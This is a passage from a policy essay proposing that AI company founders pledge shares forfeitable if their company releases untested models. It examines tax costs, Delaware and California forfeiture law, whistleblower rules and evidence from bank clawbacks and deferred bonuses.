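The escrow agent could gradually sell the shares and buy US government bonds. If the agent sold half the shares at $83 and the price then fell 60%, the account would hold $700 million before tax, compared with $400 million if it had kept all the shares. The founder could receive the interest. Ten-year government bonds yielded about 5% in early December 2026, or $50 million a year on $1 billion. Short-dated bonds would be safer because their prices fall less when interest rates rise.

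Tax is the largest cost of selling shares and putting the money in government bonds. A founder in California who paid almost nothing for the shares could owe about 37% of the proceeds in federal and state tax, so selling $1 billion of shares might leave $630 million. Someone who planned to sell eventually would just be paying the tax early. But Anthropic's founders intend to give away 80% of their equity, and they would generally owe no such tax on shares they donated directly. Their lock-up also prevents most sales for now. Like any fixed sum, the money wouldn't grow if a breach made the company far more valuable.

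A bond meant only to deter could therefore reasonably stay in shares. If it is also meant to pay victims, the founder could add $200 million of short-dated government bonds to the $1 billion of shares, which would leave money for victims even if an accident made the shares worthless. At the same tax rate, the founder would have to sell about $320 million of shares to buy the government bonds.

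## Whether courts would enforce the forfeiture

A founder about to lose $1 billion of shares can afford to fight the forfeiture in court, and their best argument would be that it is a penalty. A bond can be written as either a penalty or a condition, which is an event on which someone's right to money or property depends. American courts generally won't enforce a penalty for breaking a contract, but they usually will enforce a condition.

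The choice affects how large the pledge has to be. The earlier estimate of a 50% chance of forfeiture assumed a 70% chance that the forfeiture would survive a legal challenge. On that estimate, a founder facing a 20% gain had to pledge a third of their shares. The required pledge would fall to 24% if better drafting raised the chance of surviving a challenge to 95%, and rise to 77% if bad drafting lowered that chance to 30%.

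### Penalty or condition

When someone breaks a contract, a court normally makes them pay for the loss they caused. The parties can agree on the amount in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages, but it has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. If a builder agrees to pay a hotel $10,000 for each day the work is late, and the hotel would lose roughly that much, a court will enforce the payment. If the agreed amount is $1 million a day, the court will probably call it a penalty and award only the actual loss.

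An equity bond does badly on this test because its size depends on what would deter the founder, not on anyone's loss. The charity that receives the shares loses nothing when the company releases an untested model. The public might lose a great deal, but courts usually consider the loss to the other party to the contract. In the earlier example, the expected cost to people other than the company's owners is $1.5 billion, which makes a $1 billion forfeiture look moderate, but that estimate rests on a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the founder's lawyers could easily attack it.

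When an entitlement depends on a condition, nobody has to estimate a loss. An employee whose bonus depends on still working for the company in December can't call it a penalty if they resign in November and get no bonus, because they were never entitled to it. A founder would lose the same shares under each of the three versions below, but a Delaware court would probably treat them differently. Delaware law matters most because Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation.

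| What the contract provides | Probable treatment in Delaware |
|---|---|
| The founder promises that the company won't release an untested model, and will hand over $1 billion of shares if it does | Agreed damages for a broken promise, which the court may reject as a penalty |
| The agent returns the shares after five years if the company has released no untested model | A condition, which the court will probably enforce as written |
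| The founder holds the shares through a limited liability company (LLC), and the founder's interest passes to the charity if the company releases an untested model | A forfeiture that Delaware's LLC statute allows |

### What Delaware's courts have enforced

The Delaware Supreme Court case *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* concerned six partners who left Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, in 2010 and 2011 and joined other firms in the same business. Their partnership agreement spread part of their money over four years and made each payment conditional on their not having competed. The firm withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each of them. A lower court ordered it to pay because it found the clause to be an unreasonable restraint of trade. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2024, reasoning that liquidated damages are a remedy for breaking a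 promise, whereas these partners had failed to meet a condition for payment. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether there was a real dispute over whether they had competed.

The agreement also withheld payment from partners who breached a separate set of promises, one of which was not to compete. The lower court found those promises too broad to bind anyone, and concluded that the partners couldn't have breached them. Cantor Fitzgerald won because the other condition depended only on whether a partner had competed. A safety bond likewise needs a trigger that doesn't depend on whether the founder broke a binding promise. If the trigger is "a breach of the safety policy", the founder can argue that the policy was too vague to be a binding promise. That argument fails if the trigger is releasing a model without a signed certificate.

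The court also relied on a Delaware statute that lets partnership agreements contain penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary contract couldn't, and a matching statute covers LLCs. A founder could therefore put the pledged shares into an LLC with an independent trustee as the other member. This arrangement is probably the safest form for a bond under Delaware law.

However, a forfeiture clause may not deter people even if courts would enforce it. Cantor Fitzgerald's internal documents suggested that it used its forfeiture clause to avoid paying an estimated 40% of its former partners.

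The clause can also reach shares that the holder has already sold, and it can apply to people who are not rich. Robert Rutledge managed a plant for LKQ, a car-parts company, on a salary of $109,000. He agreed to give up his stock awards, or the money from selling them, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one within that period, in 2021, and LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, referred questions in the case to the Delaware Supreme Court. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), the Delaware court confirmed that the reasoning about conditions applies outside partnerships and to clawbacks. It left room for an exception if a clawback was so long and ruinous that it left an unsophisticated employee with no real choice. A month later, the Seventh Circuit held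 in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2025) that LKQ could enforce the clauses.

A company can't save an overly broad promise by asking the court for a different remedy. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortiline, Inc. v. McCall* (2025), a pipe supplier sued a founder and other former employees who had promised not to compete in exchange for stock options. After the court found the promises too broad, the company dropped its request for an order to stop them and sought damages instead, arguing that damages, like a forfeiture, only move money. The court replied that the outcome depends on what the clause requires of the employee. These employees had promised not to compete, whereas Rutledge had agreed to give up a benefit if he competed. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in February 2026.

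### What survives a forfeiture

Besides pledging equity, the founder might promise in the bond to cooperate with the auditor, keep test details secret and refuse replacement shares. These promises need to remain binding after the forfeiture, but for almost a year Delaware law left it unclear whether they would.

Alan Doorly co-founded a fire-alarm business and stayed on after North American Fire bought it. In 2022 he exchanged 700,000 ordinary units in the buyer for 300,000 units with conditions attached, and promised not to compete or poach staff. North American Fire dismissed him in December 2023 for setting up a rival, and he automatically forfeited all his units, vested and unvested. The company then sued him for breaking his promises. In March 2025 a lower court dismissed the claim. It held that the units were all Doorly had received for his promises, so once he forfeited them the promises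 lacked consideration, the thing of value that each side must give to make a contract binding. A founder who had promised not to accept replacement shares after a forfeiture could have used the same argument to accept $1 billion of them the next day.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 3 February 2026 in *North American Fire Ultimate Holdings, LP v. Alan Doorly*. Courts assess consideration as of the time the parties make the contract, so a later forfeiture doesn't release the holder from their promises. A bond therefore has to give the founder something at the start, but the other founders' pledges or the annual fee suggested earlier should be enough.

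### From competition to safety

No court is known to have ruled on a forfeiture for breaking an AI safety promise. In one respect, a safety bond should be easier to defend than the clauses in these cases, because it doesn't stop anyone from taking another job. Judges are suspicious of contracts that keep people from working, which is why many American states review forfeitures for competing with a former employer.

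The case for enforcement is also weaker against people who did not choose the event that triggers the forfeiture. The Delaware cases rest partly on choice, because someone who resigns to join a rival has decided that the new job is worth losing the money. A chief executive who releases an untested model has made a similar decision, but an engineer who hears about it afterwards has not. A co-founder who doesn't control releases falls in between. The Delaware Supreme Court cited a standard summary of contract law under which judges need not go out of their way to avoid a forfeiture if the person losing out controlled the event or accepted the risk, and a co-founder who signed a joint pledge with legal advice has accepted the risk.

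The other weakness is that the forfeited equity in these cases was a benefit on top of ordinary pay. In a decision that the Delaware court followed, a judge described a vice president's repayment of $200,000 as "returning a supplemental benefit". A founder who pledges shares already owns them, so losing them looks more like a punishment. The founder might address this by swapping ordinary shares for a new class whose terms include the forfeiture, much as Doorly gave up unconditional units for conditional ones.

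### California looks behind the wording

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where courts are less likely to enforce a forfeiture just because the contract frames it as a failed condition. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan Assn* (1998), an architect borrowed $2.3 million while waiting to sell a house. The lender agreed to waive its fee for early repayment as long as no interest payment arrived more than 15 days late. One did, and the lender charged him about $113,000 when he sold the house and repaid the loan early. It argued that he had failed to meet the condition for the waiver. The California Supreme Court found that the fee was a penalty for paying late, because the late payment did not affect what the lender lost through early repayment.

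A founder's lawyers would say the same about an escrow that returns the shares only if no untested release occurs. The lawyers would have to prove that the amount was unreasonable when the parties signed, so the contract should record how the parties estimated the danger to the public. California law also lets a court relieve someone from a forfeiture if they fully compensate the other side, but not if their breach was wilful, grossly negligent or fraudulent. A chief executive who knowingly skipped the tests would be unlikely to get this relief, though a co-founder who had argued against the release might.

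The parties can reduce the risk by choosing Delaware law. California courts usually respect such a choice if the contract has a real connection with Delaware, unless it conflicts with a fundamental California policy, such as protecting employees' wages.

### When the shares are somebody's pay

David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company stock at a 25% discount. He would lose the stock if he resigned within two years of receiving it. He resigned in March 1996, forfeited 82 shares and sued for the cash he had given up for them. After 11 years of litigation, the California Supreme Court agreed in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009) that restricted stock counts as wages, but held that he had not earned the shares because he had not stayed for the two years.

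An AI company could apply this reasoning to a safety tester's new grant. If the tester earns the shares only after three years without falsifying a certificate, a tester who falsifies one has arguably not earned them. Taking back vested shares is much riskier, because California's Labor Code forbids employers to recover wages they have paid, and employees can't waive that protection.

A bond covering the whole staff would be legally riskier still, because most employees don't control releases the way Schachter controlled whether he stayed. In 1995 a California appeal court stopped the department store Neiman Marcus from docking its sales staff's commissions for returned goods that it couldn't trace to the person who had sold them. Taking shares from 4,000 employees over a release that a handful of executives approved looks similar.

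Courts are more likely to enforce the forfeiture against founders who volunteer than against employees. Founders typically bought their shares for almost nothing when they started the company, so the shares are mostly property and not wages. They also have their own lawyers, which makes the choice of Delaware law more likely to hold. Employees who live and work in California can generally cancel an employer-required clause that applies another state's law, unless their own lawyer negotiated it. The difference would shrink if the board made pledging a condition of the chief executive's job, or if the pledged shares came from annual stock awards.

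### Reporting the breach

A bond relies on insiders to report breaches, so it must not penalize them for reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. Skipping a safety test doesn't itself violate securities law, but telling investors that the company always runs the test might.

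Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier AI developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, or from using contracts to silence them. It protects these employees if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and they report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

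SB 53 doesn't mention a private trustee or auditor, who would need the evidence to enforce a bond. The contract therefore has to name them as permitted recipients and waive the company's confidentiality rights against anyone who informs them in good faith. It should also let employees send the same report to the attorney general, because SB 53 would then protect the employees it covers.

If a bond covered all staff, a regulator could well see the $150,000 that an employee would lose by reporting a breach as an obstacle to reporting it. Exempting that employee's shares from forfeiture, as suggested earlier, would help to meet this objection. The contract should also never make disclosure a trigger for forfeiture, because that would repeat the worst feature of OpenAI's exit terms.

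### Who can sue

If only the founder and the company sign the bond, normally only they can enforce it, and after a profitable release neither may want to. Shareholders can sometimes sue on a company's behalf when its directors have a conflict of interest. But they may have little reason to, because they would have to pay lawyers, the founder's shares would go to a charity, and the release may have made the shareholders richer.

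Courts also let an outsider sue on a contract that the parties made for its benefit. A charity named in the bond would probably qualify as a third-party beneficiary, but members of the public would not, because the bond protects them but contains no specific promise to them. If the charity is chosen by lot after the forfeiture, as suggested earlier, no charity could show beforehand that the contract was for its benefit. An independent trustee should therefore sign the contract as a party, with a duty to enforce it and money set aside to do so.

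The escrow agent can't fill this role. It must follow its written instructions exactly, and either side can sue it if it doesn't. It has no duty to investigate, so if nobody sends a notice, it will return the shares on the agreed date.

But the agent's possession of the shares affects who suffers from delay. Cantor Fitzgerald still held its former partners' money, so they had to sue, and the case was unfinished more than 12 years after the last of them left. LKQ, by contrast, had to sue Rutledge for money he had already received. A bond should direct the agent to transfer the shares as soon as the arbitrators rule, so that a founder who disagrees has to sue to get them back.

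A government could avoid many of these problems by making the pledge a legal requirement. American coal companies have to post a bond before they receive a mining permit, and the regulator can take it if they don't restore the land. A licence to release frontier models could carry a similar condition. A settlement with a state could also include a pledge of shares and let the attorney general enforce it. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure after it accepted conditions on how it makes safety decisions, and a similar agreement could include such a pledge. The contract rule against penalties doesn't apply to fines that a statute authorizes, although the US Constitution forbids excessive ones.

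### Directors with shares at stake

A bond on a founder's own shares leaves the board legally free to release the model, so shareholders would struggle to argue that the directors had signed away their judgement. But the bond gives a founder who sits on the board a personal interest in the decision. If Amodei had pledged $1 billion and voted to delay a release until the auditor finished, a shareholder could accuse him of protecting his own money at the company's expense. Delaware courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but they defer much less when the people who control the outcome have a large personal stake in it.

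Directors without such a stake could approve the bond at the start, with full disclosure, and let the chief executive keep making release decisions. This is better than the usual remedy of leaving those decisions to the unconflicted directors, which would defeat the purpose of the bond. Approval is easier to justify at Anthropic and OpenAI because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Companies often promise to cover losses that officers incur in their work, so the founder should also give up any right to reimbursement.

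### Changing the contract later

The parties to a contract can usually agree to change or cancel it. If a founder's bond is a contract with a company that the founder helps to run, the two could quickly agree to cancel it. A clause forbidding amendments wouldn't prevent this, because the parties could amend that clause too.

Naming a charity as beneficiary gives only partial protection. California's Civil Code lets a third party enforce a contract made for its benefit until the parties rescind it. Under the general American rule, the parties lose the power to cancel once the beneficiary has sued, relied on the promise or accepted it at either party's request, so they can still cancel a bond the charity doesn't know about.

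If the trustee is a party, nobody can amend the bond without the trustee's consent. An irrevocable trust is stronger, because a trustee who returned the shares early without good reason would breach a legal duty. If the founder uses an LLC, the trustee needs a veto over changes to its agreement and also over a merger or dissolution, either of which the founder could use to remove the forfeiture clause.

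## What forfeitable pay has done in banks and public companies

Forfeiture may not change what people do, even if courts will enforce it. Economists have studied whether executives at banks and listed companies, which have put pay at risk for many years, are more careful when they could lose their pay. The evidence concerns financial losses and accounting errors, and no known study examines people who stood to lose shares for breaking a safety promise.

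### Bank chiefs with more shares did no better in 2008

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, used data on 95 large American banks to test whether owning shares made executives careful. If it did, the banks whose chief executives owned the most should have come through the 2008 financial crisis best. The researchers calculated how much each chief executive stood to gain at the end of 2006 from a 1% rise in the share price. They then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size, past returns and book value.

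Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks typically had lower returns in the financial crisis if their chief executives stood to gain or lose more dollars when the share price moved. When that amount was about 4.7 times as large, the bank's return was typically 9.6 percentage points lower. But they found no significant link with share returns when they measured the chief executive's stake as a percentage of the bank. The safest reading is that equity didn't help. Large cash bonuses and stock options, which many people blamed for the crisis, made no clear difference either.

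In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, the median chief executive held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay. By the end of 2008 the average loss on shares alone was $31.5 million, though the median was $5.1 million. More than three quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged, and suggest that they took risks they believed would be good for shareholders.

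A risk can be good for a bank's shareholders and bad for everyone else, because banks run mostly on borrowed money. In this sample, shareholders' own capital averaged 6.7% of assets. Suppose a bank with $100 of assets makes a bet with an even chance of gaining $8 or losing $10. On average the bet loses $1. But the shareholders have only $6.70 to lose, so they come out 65 cents ahead on average, and depositors, lenders or taxpayers bear the rest of the $10 loss if the bet fails.

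An AI founder's ordinary shareholding therefore can't serve as a bond. A frontier developer usually owes much less relative to its value than a bank does, but limited liability leaves the public, like a bank's lenders, bearing losses the company can't pay for. The study provides less evidence about forfeiture itself, because the bank chiefs could lose money only through the share price and wouldn't have forfeited their shares for breaking a rule.

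### What the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman had already sold

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, became the standard examples of executives ruined by their own mistakes. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, held shares that had been worth $931 million more at their peak. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, used the executives' regulatory filings to add up what the top five people at each bank had taken out since 2000. The amounts are in 2009 dollars and leave out salaries:

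| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000 to 2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Stock left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Fuld alone made $461 million from selling shares. Shareholders who held their shares throughout lost most of their money, and neither bank recovered any of the bonuses.

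The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start counting at the end of 2006, when share prices were near their peak, while Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000. Both conclude that the executives didn't see the collapse coming, because otherwise they would have sold all their shares. The studies differ on whether pay could have encouraged the risks, an idea that Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the managerial incentives hypothesis. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that executives who cash out every year have an incentive to favour short-term gains, even if those gains risk a disaster at some unknown date. They don't claim to have shown that any executive acted on this incentive.

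Both banks already had a holding period, which is the most useful detail for an equity bond. Executives generally had to wait five years before selling an award of shares. That would restrain someone in their first few years, but most of these executives had been there much longer, so each year another old award became free to sell. Between 2000 and 2007, Lehman's top executives sold about 23.5 million shares, more than the 18.8 million they still held in 2008.

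A bond that released the oldest shares as new ones came in would have the same weakness. The founder would always have $1 billion in escrow but could steadily sell the released shares and keep the cash even after a later breach. Keeping one block of shares in escrow until the promise ends would prevent this. The founder could still sell shares that weren't pledged, which is a good reason to ask for a large pledge at the start.

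### Fewer restatements, and more cuts to research

Clawbacks have a better record than plain share ownership, at least on the narrow problem they penalise. A company that finds errors in its published accounts must correct them, which is called a restatement. From about 2005, many American companies let their boards recover executives' pay after a restatement, usually only if there had been misconduct.

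Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, compared 343 non-financial companies that adopted a clawback policy with 1,840 that didn't, from 2000 to 2009. The adopters later had to restate 11.9% of the annual accounts they issued before adopting the policy and 1.3% of those they issued afterwards. Restatements also became rarer at other companies. After allowing for this and for differences between the companies, Chan and colleagues still found a fall of about eight percentage points, or about six when they compared only companies that closely resembled each other.

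Companies that adopted clawbacks had previously been slightly more likely than others to misstate their accounts. This counts against the possibility that honest companies adopted clawbacks to advertise their honesty and that the policy itself changed nothing.

A more worrying possibility is that the errors continued and fewer people reported them. Executives could now lose pay over a restatement, which gave them a new reason not to admit errors. Auditors charged adopters less and finished sooner, which might mean the accounts had improved or the auditors were checking less carefully. Misstatements took about 15 months on average to come to light, so some errors from the last years studied may not have been discovered yet. Chan and colleagues got similar results when they dropped 2009, which answers the doubt about late discovery but not the others.

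Three years later, the same team found that executives had partly switched to other ways of raising reported profit (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*). The study matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies. An executive can inflate profit through accounting judgements, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. That can lead to a restatement and then a clawback. Cutting research or advertising also raises this year's profit, but it is legal and never triggers a clawback.

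After adopting clawbacks, companies managed their reported profits less through generous accounting and more through real spending cuts. Among adopters, 58% made this switch, compared with 30% of matched companies. Total profit management didn't fall, and by one estimate it rose slightly. Companies that made more of these cuts had better reported profits and share returns for a while, but the advantage was gone after three years. The switch was concentrated in fast-growing companies and those whose investors traded in and out quickly.

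AI developers are fast-growing companies under heavy pressure from rivals, so something similar seems likely. If founders could lose $1 billion for skipping six named tests, the company would probably run those tests, but it might staff them by moving people off safety research that the contract doesn't mention. If the bond covered only public releases, the company could also use an untested model internally for months.

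### The American rule since it became compulsory

Rule 10D-1 made clawbacks compulsory for listed companies, which had to adopt policies by December 2023. Unlike most earlier policies, it applies even without misconduct. Researchers at Buffalo and Colorado compared companies that had to adopt a policy because of the rule with those that already had one. The University at Buffalo's *Federal regulation makes companies more honest* (2025) reports that the newly affected companies improved their financial reporting and didn't raise chief executives' pay to make up for the risk. The University of Colorado's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) reports that these companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results sooner.

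The rise in audit fees is encouraging, because fees had fallen after companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily. A rule with no exception for honest mistakes gives executives a reason to pay for closer checking. A founder who would forfeit shares regardless of fault might similarly spend more on testing. But such a strict rule would suit a clear-cut act, such as releasing a model without a certificate, much better than a judgement about risk.

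Investors seem to have liked the rule. Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani (2025), in *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions*, found that when regulators first proposed it in 2015, shares in companies without a clawback gained 0.6% more than would otherwise have been expected. The Weinberg Center's *More Exciting Scholarship from Professor Mahmud* adds that companies with powerful managers and weak boards were among the most likely to benefit, while fast-growing companies and heavy spenders on research were less likely to. Investors in an AI developer might therefore welcome a bond less than the average gain suggests.

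Companies rarely recover pay. *Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) cites a count for the first half of 2026, in which companies flagged 142 corrections of errors in their accounts, 57 said they had checked whether executives owed anything, and four disclosed that they had recovered pay. Another four hadn't finished checking. The rule covers even small corrections, as the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains, and many errors don't affect anyone's bonus, so these numbers don't show that boards are ignoring it. Companies appear to have changed their behaviour with very few recoveries, which fits OpenAI's experience that a threat can work without being carried out. But these companies knew that auditors would check their accounts every year.

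### Bonuses that British bankers had to wait for

After the financial crisis, British regulators tried to make bankers think further ahead by delaying their bonuses. Under rules that took effect in 2016, banks had to defer at least 40% of the most senior managers' bonuses, and at least 60% of the largest ones. These managers had to wait up to seven years for the deferred part and received none of it in the first three. Banks also had to pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar securities, and could cancel the unpaid part if misconduct or a serious failure of risk management came to light.

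In October 2025 the regulators cut the wait to four years and let senior managers receive their first instalment after one. They said Britain's rules had become stricter than those of other financial centres, which made it harder for British banks to recruit. Sam Woods, the Bank of England's head of bank supervision, argued that the change would cut red tape without bringing back the reckless pay of the years before 2008.

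Nobody can say with much confidence what the long wait achieved, because it applied to all the large banks at once and new rules made them hold more capital at around the same time. Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka tested the idea in a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England in 2018. Participants took less risk when they could lose a bonus later, but the effect weakened when they had to beat a demanding target to get any bonus at all. The race between AI developers looks more like the version with the demanding target.

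Longer deferral can also backfire in theory. In a model that Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp published in 2022, a moderate wait can make managers work harder at controlling risk. But managers value distant pay less, so a very long wait makes rewarding that work expensive, and the bank accepts less effort from them. This objection is weaker for founders, who already own their shares and often expect to keep most of them for years.

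Whether four years is long enough depends on how quickly breaches come to light. In the earlier calculation, 60% of breaches would eventually lead to forfeiture, half of those within the first year. On those figures, 56% of breaches would lead to forfeiture under a four-year escrow and almost 60% under a seven-year one, so the shorter escrow is nearly as effective. If half of those breaches took four years to surface instead of one, the figures would be 30% and 42%. In that slower case, a founder would have to pledge 56% of their shares for four years, or 40% for seven, to deter a breach with a 20% gain.

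### Two banks where executives did lose their pay

At Wells Fargo, an American bank, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened about two million accounts that customers may not have asked for. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure in December 2013. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, most of them junior. In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined it $185 million, and senators questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, in public.

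A week after that hearing, the independent directors took $41 million of unvested shares from Stumpf and $19 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. In April 2017, after their own investigation, they recovered another $28 million that the bank had already paid Stumpf and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options. Each lost almost $70 million in total. By press estimates, Stumpf still had roughly $100 million in shares and retirement benefits.

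A board can take a great deal of money from a chief executive, but these directors acted almost three years after the newspaper report, and only once the fines had made the scandal impossible to ignore. Their investigation traced the problem back to at least 2002, yet an executive who had retired in 2010 would probably have kept everything. The directors also had to work out the penalty after the fact, whereas a bond would set it in advance and let arbitrators decide whether to impose it.

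In March 2023, with Credit Suisse close to failure, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with large state guarantees. In May the finance ministry ordered cuts to bonuses that Credit Suisse had awarded but not yet paid. The executive board lost all of theirs, managers one level down lost half, and those on the next level lost a quarter. The order affected about 1,000 people and cancelled 50 to 60 million Swiss francs in bonuses.

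Some of the managers went to court, and in 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the ministry had lacked a sufficient legal basis for taking pay they had already been awarded. The ruling was open to appeal. The ministry had set the cuts by rank, without having to show what each manager had done wrong. A bond would have a stronger legal basis because the founder agrees to the trigger beforehand.

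Credit Suisse had also paid some bonuses as awards that did contain their own trigger, becoming worthless if the bank's riskiest bonds did. When the Swiss regulator wrote off those bonds in March 2023, about $400 million of deferred pay was reportedly lost too. Nobody had to assess any individual's conduct. But people can still dispute whether such a trigger was properly met. This one depended on the regulator's order, which the same court found unlawful in October 2025. The regulator said it would appeal.

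### Shares or a fixed sum of money

Some economists concluded from the crisis that bankers' forfeitable pay shouldn't be in shares. The Squam Lake group, fifteen economists including Stulz, proposed in 2010 that large financial firms hold back part of each senior manager's pay for several years as a fixed number of dollars. The managers would lose this money if the firm went bankrupt or needed a government rescue, and they would get no more than the fixed sum however well the firm did.

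The group objected to shares because they reward risk. A banker with $10 million of shares gains from a bet that might double the price, while a banker owed a fixed $10 million can only lose from it. When the trigger for forfeiture is bankruptcy, the shares are also worthless anyway, so threatening to take them adds no deterrent.

William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made a related proposal in October 2014. A bank would defer part of the pay of senior managers and others who could expose it to large risks, and owe them that money as debt for perhaps a decade. If the bank received a large fine, this "performance bond" would cover much of the fine before shareholders paid. Dudley thought people would watch their colleagues and speak up early, because someone else's misconduct could cost them money. That is plausible before any misconduct occurs, but afterwards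 everyone with pay at stake would have a reason to keep quiet, as with a bond covering all of a company's staff.

Dudley's trigger would do very little at an AI developer today. A violation of California's SB 53 carries a fine of at most $1 million, so a bond that only paid the fine would cost the executives no more than that in total.

Supporters of equity can reply, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue, that a share price reflects a company's long-term prospects, at least when investors understand them, so shareholders have a reason to look beyond this year's profit. Shares also rise in value as the prize grows, and founders may have little else to pledge.

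The formula used earlier can be adapted to compare the two. Suppose a founder with shares worth *W* sells a fraction *f* of them and puts the cash in escrow. Ignoring tax, the founder still has *W* if the company keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise, the remaining shares rise to *W*(1 − *f*)(1 + *g*), and the founder keeps the cash with probability 1 − *p*. The founder gains nothing on average from the breach if

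(1 − *f*)*g* ≤ *pf*, which is the same as *f* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *p*).

For pledged shares the requirement was *f* ≥ *g*/(*p*(1 + *g*)). The table compares them, and the last column assumes that the founder pays 37% tax on the sale:

| Gain from the breach | Chance of forfeiture | Pledged as shares | Sold and held as cash | The same, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 19% | 18% | 26% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% | 29% | 39% |
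| 20% | 10% | Impossible | 67% | 76% |
| 400% | 90% | 89% | 82% | 88% |
| 400% | 50% | Impossible | 89% | 93% |

Before tax, cash always requires a smaller fraction than shares do, unless forfeiture is certain, in which case the fractions are equal. A founder who sells shares gives up the profit they would have made on them after a breach, so the sale reduces the temptation to breach as well as providing cash to forfeit. This is a version of the Squam Lake argument. Adding a fixed sum while leaving the shareholding untouched works less well because the temptation remains as strong as before.

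Tax reverses the result in the ordinary case. With a 20% gain and even odds, a founder would have to sell 39% of their shares to raise the cash, but would have to pledge only 33% if they used the shares themselves, and would get those back untaxed. So shares seem the better choice for a promise about public releases, where a breach is easy to see. For promises about what happens inside the company, cash can work where shares can't, but a founder would have to sell at least two thirds of their shares to raise it. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so paying for better inspection is much more realistic.

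### Why the record may flatter a bond for AI

The clearest success in this evidence is the fall in restatements, but company accounts are unusually easy to police. Every listed company must publish them in a standard form and pay an outside auditor to check them, and any restatement is public and dated. AI developers have no equivalent system. They don't have to announce that last year's safety tests were worthless, and outsiders may not know a model exists until the company releases it. Clawbacks reduced restatements at companies that were already audited regularly, so their success is weak evidence that a bond would work without regular audits.

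The executives in these studies also faced smaller temptations than an AI developer might. An executive who overstates profits might raise the share price by a few per cent for a year or two, and will probably have to give the gain back when the truth comes out, whereas a developer that wins a lead by skipping tests might keep it. A large enough gain would outweigh any pledge that a founder would accept, but the studies can't show how large, because the executives in them never faced a comparable temptation.

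The switch from false accounts to cuts in research probably transfers best to AI developers, because it can happen wherever people can meet a target by neglecting something else. A bond could require the auditor to publish, with each certificate, how many people and how much computing power the company had devoted to safety work that the bond didn't cover. The founder wouldn't lose any shares if those numbers fell, but outsiders could see what the six tests had displaced.
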